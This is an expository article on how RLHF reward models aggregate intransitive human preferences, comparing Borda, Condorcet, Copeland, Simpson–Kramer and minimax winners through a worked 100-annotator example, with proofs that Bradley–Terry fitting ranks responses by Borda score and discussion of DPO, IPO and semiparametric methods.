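# Borda, Condorcet and minimax winners as training targets when human preferences are intransitive

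## What a preference cycle is and how each rule names a winner

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what annotators choose. These methods are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good, and RLHF makes use of this difference.

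Annotators often disagree, so a developer who trains one model on all their comparisons has to combine conflicting judgments into a single standard. Voting theorists have studied this task for centuries and found that pooled preferences can form a cycle, in which a majority prefers response A to response B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A preference cycle can contain three or more responses, and no ranking agrees with every majority in it. A developer who trains a model on these comparisons therefore decides, knowingly or not, which ranking or mixture of responses counts as the right one.

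Nicolas de Condorcet described preference cycles in 1785, in an essay on majority decisions. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a rival voting method that never produces a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, both ideas had medieval forerunners. Ramon Llull (c. 1235–1315) proposed voting by pairwise majorities, and Nicolas Cusanus (1401–1464) proposed a variant of Borda's count.

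### The 100-annotator example

For a single prompt and a short list of responses, the basic data are a table of preference probabilities, where P(y ≻ z) is the chance that a random annotator prefers response y to response z. Ignoring ties, P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) add up to 1. The majority margin of y over z is P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y), which is positive when a majority prefers y.

Suppose that 100 annotators each rank three responses from best to worst:

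| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, C |
| 20 | B, C, A |
| 40 | C, A, B |
| 5 | A, C, B |

Counting heads for each pair gives the preference probabilities, with each entry showing the share of annotators who prefer the row response to the column response:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | – |

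So A beats B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but pooling them produces a cycle because different people make up each majority. This is called Condorcet's paradox. The 80 who prefer A to B are everyone outside the second row of the first table. The 55 who prefer B to C are the people in the top two rows, and the 60 who prefer C to A are those in the middle two. Nobody belongs to all three majorities.

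In the textbook example of a cycle, which Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, one third of the population holds each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each response then beats the next by two to one. The three responses are interchangeable in this population, so any rule that treats responses alike has to declare a tie or pick an even mixture. Unlike the uneven groups above, this example therefore cannot show how such rules differ. Three responses are enough to study the problem in general, because Liu and colleagues prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, provided that no pair of responses is exactly tied.

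This example treats the 100 annotators as the whole population of interest. If they were a random sample from a larger population, a 55 to 45 split would be only about one standard error from an even split, and the cycle might be an accident of sampling. A small change in preferences would also break the cycle. If six of the annotators who rank A, B, C swapped their last two choices, C would beat B by 51 to 49.

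### From comparisons to a trained model

In the standard training pipeline, the developer first fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The first stage nearly always uses the Bradley–Terry model, which connects scores to preference probabilities:

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

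Only the difference between two scores matters. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even split, a difference of 1 to a 73% preference and a difference of 3 to about 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The link function converts a score difference into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function σ, but any increasing function F with F(t) = 1 − F(−t) could be used, and each choice of F corresponds to a different assumption about the noise in people's answers.

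To find the scores, the developer minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. Each comparison in which an annotator preferred y to z adds

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

to the total. If the scores put y ahead by 2, the comparison adds 0.13. If they put the two responses level it adds 0.69, and if they put z ahead by 2 it adds 2.13. Minimising the sum is the same as choosing the scores under which the observed answers are most probable.

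Bradley–Terry scores can fit the preferences between any two of the responses exactly. For A and B alone, the loss is smallest when r(A) − r(B) equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The corresponding difference is ln(55/45), about 0.20, for B over C and ln(60/40), about 0.41, for C over A. These three differences sum to about 2, but r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) sum to zero whatever the scores are, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the table.

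Changing the link function would not help. Liu and colleagues assume nothing about its shape and require only that a response get a higher score than another if a majority prefers it. They prove that, when there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no preference cycle. The example shows why a cycle rules them out, since the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

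When preferences form a cycle, the loss still has a minimum, and the scores at that minimum still rank the responses. With unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each response, the ranking follows their Borda scores, which are defined below. Nothing in the training run shows that the ranking contradicts a majority preference. Real reward models are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons, and one neural network has to score every response to every prompt, so changing one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues set these complications aside to isolate the step in which conflicting preferences become one score, and the example here does the same.

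In the second stage the developer looks for a response distribution π that earns a high average score without moving far from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this training:

maximise E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the second term is the KL penalty. If nothing else restricts π, the solution is to multiply each response's reference probability by e^(r(y)/τ) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller τ makes the trained model favour higher-scoring responses more strongly. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1, the model produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when τ = 0.1, and about 148 times as often when τ = 0.02. Liu and colleagues note that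 τ is typically small in practice, and they analyse the limit in which it goes to zero and the top-scoring response gets all the probability. A very small difference in scores can then determine what the model produces, and in a cycle that difference may reflect only which majority preference the fit failed to match.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) count direct preference optimisation (DPO) among the methods with the same limitation. DPO merges the two stages and has no separate reward model, but its loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

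### The rules and their winners

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. The example has none, since A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B. A Condorcet winner can still exist when some responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a table of four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 per cent. No scores can agree with all the majorities in that table, but the fourth response is still the best by majority preference. Choosing a winner is harder when the top responses themselves form a cycle, because then no response beats all the others.

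The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the comparison pool, the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. If the pool is uniform over the other responses, A wins with a score of (0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60, followed by C with (0.60 + 0.45)/2 = 0.525 and B with (0.20 + 0.55)/2 = 0.375. Voting textbooks usually present the same rule as a points system. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. A then has 120 points, C has 105 and B has 75, and dividing by the maximum of 200 gives the scores above. Some authors include the response itself in the pool and count that comparison as a tie, which moves the scores towards one half but doesn't change their order when the pool is uniform.

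The Copeland score counts majority victories and ignores their size. Felsenthal (2010) dates the rule to 1951. Each response in the example beats exactly one other, so all three tie, as they must whenever a cycle of three contains all the responses. In larger sets, Copeland scores can still differ.

The Simpson–Kramer rule picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst result is 40% against C, B's is 20% against A, and C's is 45% against B. C wins because its worst defeat is by 10 points, compared with 20 for A and 60 for B.

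All of the rules so far name a single response or declare a tie. The minimax winner is a probability distribution over responses, chosen so that no response beats it more than half the time. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, defined it under the name "von Neumann winner" for systems that learn from repeated pairwise contests, such as a search engine that tries out two rankings of results on its users. In symbols, it is a set of weights p with

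Σ p(y) · P(y ≻ z) ≥ 1/2 for every response z,

where the sum runs over all responses y and a response meeting itself counts as one half. The definition has a reading as a game. Two players each choose a response in secret, and the one whose response a random annotator prefers wins. Because both choose from the same list, neither has an advantage, and John von Neumann's theorem on such games guarantees that some randomised way of playing never does worse than even. So a minimax winner always exists, which is more than one can say for a Condorcet winner.

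In the example, the minimax winner is the mixture that produces A with probability 1/9, B with probability 2/9 and C with probability 6/9. Each of the three responses wins exactly half of its contests against this mixture. A gets the smallest weight even though it has the highest Borda score, and B gets twice as much weight as A despite having the lowest Borda score by a wide margin.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
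|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | loses to C | loses to A | loses to B | none |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.525 | A |
| Copeland score | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie |
| Simpson–Kramer (lowest preference probability) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | C |
| Minimax winner (weight) | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 | a mixture, mostly C |

Copeland, Simpson–Kramer and the minimax winner can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, it has the highest Copeland score, Simpson–Kramer picks it because it has no defeats, and the minimax winner gives it probability 1. Borda can pick a different response even when a Condorcet winner exists.

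### Two rules called "minimax"

In voting theory, "minimax" is a common name for the Simpson–Kramer rule, which picks a single response, but in recent work on training language models it usually means the randomised winner. The literature mixes the two. Swamy and colleagues define their "Minimax Winner" as a distribution, yet the sources they cite for it include Simpson's 1969 paper and Kramer's 1973 paper. Halpern and colleagues call the randomised rule a maximal lottery and trace it to Kreweras and to Fishburn, who developed it systematically. The randomised winner is also called the von Neumann winner and, because it is an equilibrium of the game just described, the Nash winner.

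Both rules are called minimax because each picks the option with the best worst case. Simpson–Kramer chooses among single responses, where the best guarantee is C's 45%. The minimax winner is chosen from all probability distributions over responses, and randomising raises the best guarantee to 50%. The two rules can favour different responses, although both favour C in this example. From here on, "minimax winner" means the distribution and "Simpson–Kramer" means the rule that picks one response.

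Swamy and colleagues liken reward-model training to finding a Copeland winner, but their formula for that winner adds up margins. In their own illustration, every margin is 1, 0 or −1, so the sum equals victories minus defeats and the label "Copeland" fits. It doesn't fit when the margins are smaller. In the 100-annotator example, adding up margins gives A +0.4, C +0.1 and B −0.5, which is the Borda order, while Copeland's rule gives a tie.

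### Cyclic people, cyclic populations and poor fit

A cycle within one person means that the same annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Psychologists have argued for decades about how often this happens, and Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) treat the question as open in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, many authors on voting theory hold that voters with cyclic preferences have contradictory opinions and that a voting method should ignore them, a view Condorcet argued forcefully. This remedy does not apply to a cycle in a pooled population like the one above, because there is no faulty ballot to discard.

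Developers often cannot tell from training data which of the two has occurred, because each annotator usually judges only a few pairs and the developer sees little more than the pooled probabilities. A hundred people with consistent but different rankings could have produced the table above. So could a hundred identical people who each lean towards A over B, B over C and C over A, and who answer with some randomness. The sum of the three probabilities provides a partial test. A consistent ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any population of consistent rankers the probabilities sum to at most 2. In the example they sum to 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.95, and in the textbook version with three equal groups they sum to exactly 2. A sum clearly above 2 would show that at least some individuals are not ranking consistently,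 while a sum below 2 is consistent with both explanations.

Bradley–Terry can also fail when there is no cycle. In the earlier variation, six of the annotators who rank A, B, C switch to A, C, B. C then beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 51 to 49, and A still beats B by 80 to 20. The majority order is C, A, B, so C is a Condorcet winner. But the log-odds around the triangle still do not sum to zero, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit the table. The best available fit does not recover the majority order either, because A's Borda score is still 0.60 and C's rises only to 0.555, so the fitted reward ranks A first. A developer who optimises hard against that reward gets a model that produces A, which 60 of the 100 annotators like less than C. Munos and colleagues point out more generally that fitted scores can misorder options even when preferences are transitive.

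They add that problems can arise even when Bradley–Terry describes every pair exactly. The link function flattens large score differences, so once a response wins nearly always, raising its score further barely increases its chance of winning but still raises the average score. If training can choose only among certain mixtures of responses, the mixture with the highest average score may therefore win less often than another.

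Given these distinctions, a critic of reward models cannot fairly treat Bradley–Terry's poor predictions of held-out comparisons as evidence of cycles, or conclude that the population's majority preferences are cyclic because individuals contradict themselves.

### What the comparisons leave open

Halpern and colleagues say that reward learning usually treats disagreement among annotators as noise. Annotators are assumed to be fallible observers of a shared standard of quality, which the fitted score estimates. This is often reasonable for questions with checkable answers, and the assumption can be tested. If a single set of Bradley–Terry scores generated everyone's answers, the true preference probabilities would contain no cycle, and any cycle in the data would fade as comparisons accumulated. A cycle that persists in a large sample is therefore evidence against the assumption. In that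 case there may be no shared ranking for the scores to estimate, and fitting them settles a disagreement among annotators, much as an election does.

People who accept every number in the 100-annotator table can still disagree about what to train towards. Someone who thinks the best response is the one with the most support on average will choose A. Someone who cares most about avoiding a heavy defeat by any single rival will choose C. A third person may want a model that no fixed response can beat more than half the time, and will have to accept that it sometimes produces B, which 80 of the 100 annotators like less than A. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimated probabilities more precise but would not resolve this disagreement.

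Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that, with three or more alternatives, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets five conditions that each look reasonable. Borda's count avoids cycles but violates the condition that the collective order of two alternatives should not depend on how people rank a third. Pairwise majority voting meets that condition but can produce cycles. Even when an election has a Condorcet winner, theorists still disagree about whether the Condorcet or the Borda winner should win. When the majorities form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, and calling one response or mixture of responses correct requires a principle beyond the comparisons.

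## Why the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda score

With unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each response, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda score. In the 100-annotator example, it therefore puts A first even though a majority prefers C to A. The proof takes a few lines of calculus, but several of its assumptions often fail in real training runs.

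### The proof

Fix a prompt and let D be the comparison pool, so that D(y) is the probability of drawing response y. The developer draws two responses y and z independently from D, and a random annotator picks the better one. With unlimited data, the average loss per comparison is

L(r) = −E[ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + P(z ≻ y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)) ],

where the expectation runs over the two draws.

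For a single pair of responses y and z, let p be the share of annotators who prefer y, and let t be the score difference r(y) − r(z). The pair contributes −p log σ(t) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(t)) to the loss. The slope of this term in t is σ(t) − p, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Raising y's score therefore reduces the term as long as the model's prediction is too low. The slope has this simple form only because the link function is logistic. With any other link function F, the slope is F(t) − p multiplied by F′(t) / (F(t)(1 − F(t))). That factor generally varies from pair to pair, and the rest of the argument would then fail.

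Adding up all the pairs that involve y gives the slope of the whole loss in r(y):

∂L/∂r(y) = 2 D(y) · E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) ],

where E_z is the average over a response z drawn from the pool. At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, so whenever D(y) is positive,

E_z[ P(y ≻ z) ] = E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ].

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. If a response can be compared with itself, that comparison counts as one half on both sides. When some responses are drawn more often than others, the result holds for the Borda score that includes these self-comparisons.

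Let f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))], the average win rate that the model would predict for a response with score t. The function f is the same for every response and rises strictly with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every response y, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The loss is convex, so any scores that make all the slopes zero minimize it, and these scores are unique apart from a constant added to all of them.

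These equations depend on preferences only through the Borda scores. Two populations with the same pool and Borda scores therefore produce the same reward model, even if only one has a preference cycle.

### The fitted scores in the example

For the 100 annotators, with each pair compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.07 for C and −0.34 for B, shifted so that they sum to zero. The model's predictions differ from the true shares on every pair:

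| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 65% |
| B over C | 55% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 45% |

Each response's average predicted win rate still equals its Borda score. The model predicts that A beats B 64.9% of the time and C 55.1% of the time, which averages to 60%. For C, the predictions are 44.9% against A and 60.1% against B, an average of 52.5%. For B, they are 35.1% against A and 39.9% against C, an average of 37.5%.

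For all three pairs, the fitted probability that the majority's choice wins is about 15 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because each response's errors must cancel, and with three responses only an equal shift around the cycle does that. The fit keeps each response's average win rate but discards the circular part of the preferences, which here reverses two of the three majorities.

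This is hard to see in the training loss. The average loss is 0.6695 at the fitted scores, 0.6721 at the best scores that put C at least level with A, and 0.6931 when all three scores are equal. The reward model therefore ranks A above C because of a difference in loss of less than 0.003.

### From Zermelo's tournaments to hidden context

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between actual and predicted averages to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 treated the scoring of tournaments as a maximum-likelihood problem. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the preferences. The ranking result matters in practice mainly when that assumption fails, because when it holds, the Borda order and the majority order are the same. According to Halpern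 and colleagues, *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the modern statement.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF, and they credit Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with similar results from 2014. Their version concerns what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's answer but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the day of the week or the question asked could be others. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some comparisons record which response is more helpful and others which is more harmless, and a model trained on the combined data has no input indicating which criterion the annotator was asked to use.

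Averaging over the hidden context gives the usual table of preference probabilities, and the proof depends only on that table. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks responses by Borda score whether a cycle comes from a divided population or from individuals who contradict themselves.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a small simulation. The alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, and the model had no information about which. The average utility of 0.9 is therefore higher than that of 0.7. But its utility is zero half the time, so under the paper's definitions its Borda score is only about 0.5, while that of 0.7 is 0.8. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average utilities.

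The same paper helps explain why Borda appears here and not some other points system. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda's is the only points system, up to rescaling, whose scores can be computed from pairwise shares. Consider a rule that gives one point for each first place. If two annotators rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B, then A gets no points. If they instead rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, then A gets one point. The annotators split evenly on every pair in both cases, so the pairwise shares don't determine A's score. Copeland scores can also be computed from pairwise shares, so Borda is unique among points systems but not among all voting rules.

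### What the theorem assumes

The proof varies one response's score while holding the others fixed. A neural network cannot do this, so the averages need not match for each response separately. Halpern and colleagues report that a restricted reward model can even reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In a finite dataset, the fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal to its observed number. If every pair appears equally often, the fit ranks responses by total wins, which gives the sample's Borda order, but this can differ from the true Borda order. With 100 independent comparisons of each pair in the example, the gap of 0.075 between the Borda scores of A and C is about 1.3 standard errors, and the fit would put C above A roughly one time in ten. About 240 comparisons per pair would bring the gap to two standard errors. Real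 preference datasets are much sparser, and most pairs of responses are never compared.

A third condition is that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. If every annotator prefers A to both other responses, raising A's score always reduces the loss, so no finite score is best. A minimum exists only if, for every split of the responses into two groups, each group sometimes wins against the other. The usual remedy is to add a penalty (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that for a uniform pool, any positive λ preserves the Borda order. The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the predicted side of the equation, which remains the same increasing function of the score for every response. In an unequal pool, this holds only if the penalty weights each response by D(y). Otherwise the function differs between responses, and the order can change.

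The last assumption is that both responses come independently from one pool. Suppose instead that annotators compare A with C ten times as often as either of the other pairs, while their preferences stay the same. The fitted scores become about 0.33 for C, 0.01 for A and −0.34 for B, so C moves into first place. This already happens once the A–C pair appears more than 1.75 times as often as each of the others.

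With three responses, this result is still a Borda ranking, but for a different pool. Drawing A and C with probability 0.476 each and B with probability 0.048, then discarding pairs that match a response with itself, produces the same pair frequencies. Such a pool exists for any three responses, provided that every pair sometimes appears.

With four or more responses, there may be no pool that reproduces the frequencies, and the fitted order may not be the Borda order for any pool. For example, suppose a strong response S beats a weak response W 90% of the time. A third response, X, ties with S and beats W 55% of the time. A fourth, Y, wins 45% of the time against S, 50% against W and 45% against X. X has a higher Borda score than Y in every possible pool, because it does better than Y against both S and W and also beats Y directly. But suppose annotators see only S against W, X against W,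 and Y against S. The fit then places S above W by 2.20, X above W by 0.20 and Y below S by 0.20. This puts Y above X by 1.80, so the model predicts that Y beats X 86% of the time, although most annotators prefer X.

To work out what a reward model's ranking measures, a developer therefore needs to know how often each pair of responses appeared in the dataset, not only which responses it contains.

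### The fit as the nearest Bradley–Terry table

A more general description of the fit does without the single pool. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

E[ KL( p ‖ q ) ],

where p is the true preference probability for a pair, q is the model's prediction, and the KL divergence is between two coin tosses with those probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often the data contain it. So the fit is a projection. Among all the tables of probabilities that the reward model can express, training finds the one nearest to the true table, and it counts errors on common pairs more heavily.

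This explains why the over-compared pair changed the winner. When the three pairs are equally common, the model spreads its error evenly across them. When A–C is ten times as common, an error on that pair counts ten times as much in the loss, and the predicted share for C over A moves from 45% to 58%, close to the true 60%. The predicted share for A over B falls from 65% to 59%, further from the true 80%.

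The projection result holds for any comparison frequencies and any class of reward models, so unlike the Borda theorem, it applies to realistic training. But we can conclude less from it about the order of the responses. The nearest table can still have the wrong winner, because the KL divergence measures errors in probabilities, without extra weight for predictions that fall on the wrong side of 50%.

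Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the projection is exact. If the preferred response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋, then a Bradley–Terry model with the score log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) fits the resulting data perfectly. Developers can create such a dataset by generating "good" and "bad" responses separately. The dataset cannot contain a cycle, whatever people think of the responses, so a good fit reflects how the developer built it and does not show that human preferences are free of cycles.

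### From fitted scores to the trained model

With a KL penalty of strength τ, the second stage of training multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r(y)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability therefore increases with r(y) and so, under the theorem's conditions, with the Borda score.

The result is about changes in probability, so the most probable response need not be the Borda winner. If the reference model produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, training with the fitted scores from the example and τ = 1 moves B to about 70%, A to 16% and C to 13%. B is still by far the most common response, even though its probability has fallen, while A's has risen by 63% and C's by 33%. With τ = 0.1, A rises to 87% and C to 11%, and B almost disappears.

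Without the penalty, the response with the highest Borda score gets all the probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the maximal Borda rule in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They point out that with only two responses and an almost even split, an arbitrarily small change in opinion can move the trained model from always producing one response to always producing the other.

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces each score r(y) with τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If the language model can assign any probability to any response, these log-ratios can match any set of scores up to a shared constant. Minimising the loss therefore gives the same differences between responses as before, so the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) also ranks responses by Borda score. This result relies on the same assumptions, including the one about the comparison pool.

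### Squared loss and IPO

The logistic loss gives the Borda order through a curved function f. Squared loss gives the Borda scores themselves. Suppose that the developer fits score differences directly to majority margins by minimising

E[ (r(y) − r(z) − m(y, z))² ],

where m(y, z) is the majority margin of y over z and both responses again come independently from the pool. Setting the slope in r(y) to zero gives r(y) − E_z[r(z)] = E_z[m(y, z)]. If the scores average zero over the pool, then

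r(y) = 2 · Borda(y) − 1.

The developer does not need to know the margins in advance. Coding each answer as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gives the same minimum, because the average of these labels is the margin.

HodgeRank, a ranking method that Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim and colleagues published in 2011, uses this least-squares fit and also analyzes the residuals. In the 100-annotator example, the fitted scores are 0.133 for A, 0.033 for C and −0.167 for B. They imply margins of 0.30 for A over B, 0.10 for A over C and 0.20 for C over B, while the true margins are 0.60, −0.20 and −0.10. The difference is a pure cycle, with a margin of 0.30 for A over B, 0.30 for B over C and 0.30 for C over A. The cycle accounts for 66% of the total squared margins and the ranking for 34%. A developer can compute this split from the same comparisons, but not from the Bradley–Terry scores alone.

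Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a language model without assuming Bradley–Terry. Its objective is to

maximise E[ P(y ≻ z) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and z from a fixed distribution μ.

IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it still rewards responses by Borda score. For any response y, the average of P(y ≻ z) over z drawn from a fixed distribution μ is y's Borda score, with μ as the comparison pool. IPO therefore maximises the average Borda score subject to a KL penalty, and its solution is π_ref(y) · e^(Borda(y)/τ), rescaled to sum to 1. In practice, it trains with the squared loss above, applied to the log-ratios log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) with targets of ±1/(2τ).

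IPO does change how far the model moves. For the reference model that produces B 80% of the time, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ, IPO gives about 53% to B, 29% to A and 18% to C, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward gave 87% to A. Both methods favour A most and B least, relative to the reference. The shifts differ in size because Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, while Bradley–Terry scores are on the log-odds scale and have no upper limit. A response that always wins would get an infinite Bradley–Terry score, and no KL penalty could then keep the model close to the reference.

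IPO corresponds to Borda because its opponent is fixed. If z instead came from a competing model that could adapt to π, the objective would become the game that defines the minimax winner.

### What majority labels change

The Borda result assumes that the reward model learns from vote shares, directly or through many individual answers. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments instead reduce disagreement to a single label by majority vote, and that fitting Bradley–Terry to such labels gives Copeland's rule.

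Majority labels replace every preference probability above one half with 1 and every one below it with 0. By the theorem, the fit then ranks responses by their Borda scores in the resulting table. With a uniform pool, a response's Borda score is the proportion of other responses it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score divided by a constant.

In the example the Borda scores tie, so all three fitted scores are equal. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, and the second stage of training leaves the reference model unchanged. In practice the tie would probably not last. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) consider a symmetric cycle, where the Borda scores also tie. They expect randomness in training to give one response a slightly higher reward, which optimisation then amplifies.

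A small change in the votes affects majority labels much more than shares. In the earlier variation, where six annotators switch from A, B, C to A, C, B, a model fitted to the shares still ranks A first, although C is the Condorcet winner. The majority labels no longer contain a cycle, and C wins every comparison, so no finite scores minimise the unpenalised loss. With a penalty, the fit ranks C first, A second and B third.

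These results assume that each label reflects the majority of the whole population, which a developer rarely knows. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair, the majority label favours A over B 90% of the time, C over A 65% of the time and B over C 57% of the time. These rates are further from 50% than the original shares, but they don't reach 0% or 100%. A's average in the original example is then 0.62, against 0.54 for C and 0.34 for B, so the reward model still ranks A first, by a slightly wider margin than if the developer had kept every vote. With only one annotator per pair, each label is a random draw from the original shares, and the fit returns to the ordinary Borda order.

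## The case for the Borda ranking

Fitting an ordinary reward model produces something close to a Borda ranking, but there are good reasons to choose this ranking deliberately. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a random alternative. Every response has a score, so a full ranking always exists and the developer never needs to randomise. The score is also easy to measure by repeatedly drawing an opponent from the comparison pool and asking a random annotator which response is better. After 400 comparisons, the share of wins estimates the score with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, whether or not the preferences contain a cycle.

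### Recovering the true order without the link

Suppose that annotators are noisy judges of a real quality. Each response has a true score r*(y), and

P(y ≻ z) = F(r*(y) − r*(z))

for some strictly increasing link function F with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). Nobody needs to know F. If r*(y) > r*(y′), then y has a larger score difference than y′ against every opponent z, so P(y ≻ z) > P(y′ ≻ z) for every z. Averaging over z preserves the inequality, which gives Borda(y) > Borda(y′). The Borda order is therefore the true order, whatever the link and whatever the comparison pool.

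*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) gives this argument and extends it to a wider class of preferences. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so the Borda order never contradicts the true order.

The Bradley–Terry loss ranks by Borda score when both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from one pool, so it gets the order right even if its logistic link is wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe one way a suitable link could arise. Each response has an average utility, and each annotator perceives that utility plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses, the difference between two deviations has the same distribution for every pair, and that distribution determines the link. The fitted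 order then matches the order of average utility. The assumption of identical distributions fails when some responses divide people more than others.

This argument applies when the noise model is misspecified, but not when preferences are intransitive, because no link of this kind can produce a cycle. It also doesn't apply to some populations without cycles, including the earlier variation in which C is the Condorcet winner but Borda ranks A first. In that variation, C beats A, but A does much better than C against B, which no increasing link allows.

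### Learning the link from data

The order is enough to pick the best response, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores, and a wrong link distorts them. Consider the link

F(t) = ½σ(4(t − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(t + 1.5)),

which is nearly flat around zero, so annotators almost guess when two responses are close in quality. If three responses have true scores of 3, 1 and 0, annotators prefer the first to the second 94% of the time, the second to the third 56% of the time and the first to the third 99.9% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to evenly compared pairs finds the right order, with gaps of about 3.3 and 0.34. The first gap should be twice the second, but it is nearly ten times as large. Changing the strength of the KL penalty cannot correct this, because it rescales both gaps by the same factor.

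Like DPO, the method in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) scores each response y by the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is modeled as an increasing function of the difference between their scores. The developer can train the policy without fixing this function, called the link, beforehand, because the method learns it from the data.

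With only two responses, the data could not distinguish a steeper curve with a smaller gap from a shallower curve with a larger one, because both predict the same answers. With three or more, the gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the other two gaps. Stretching part of the scale would break this equality, so sufficiently varied comparisons determine the gaps up to a constant factor. The developer's limit on divergence from the reference model then sets that factor.

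Kallus proposes three versions:

- **PSPO** alternates between updating the policy and refitting the non-decreasing curve that best explains the answers.
- **OSPO** estimates the curve by smoothing the answers against the predicted gaps. Its design makes the policy insensitive to small errors in the curve.
- **RSPO** does not estimate a curve. It looks at two comparisons at a time and trains the policy to predict the larger gap where the annotator's choice supports it.

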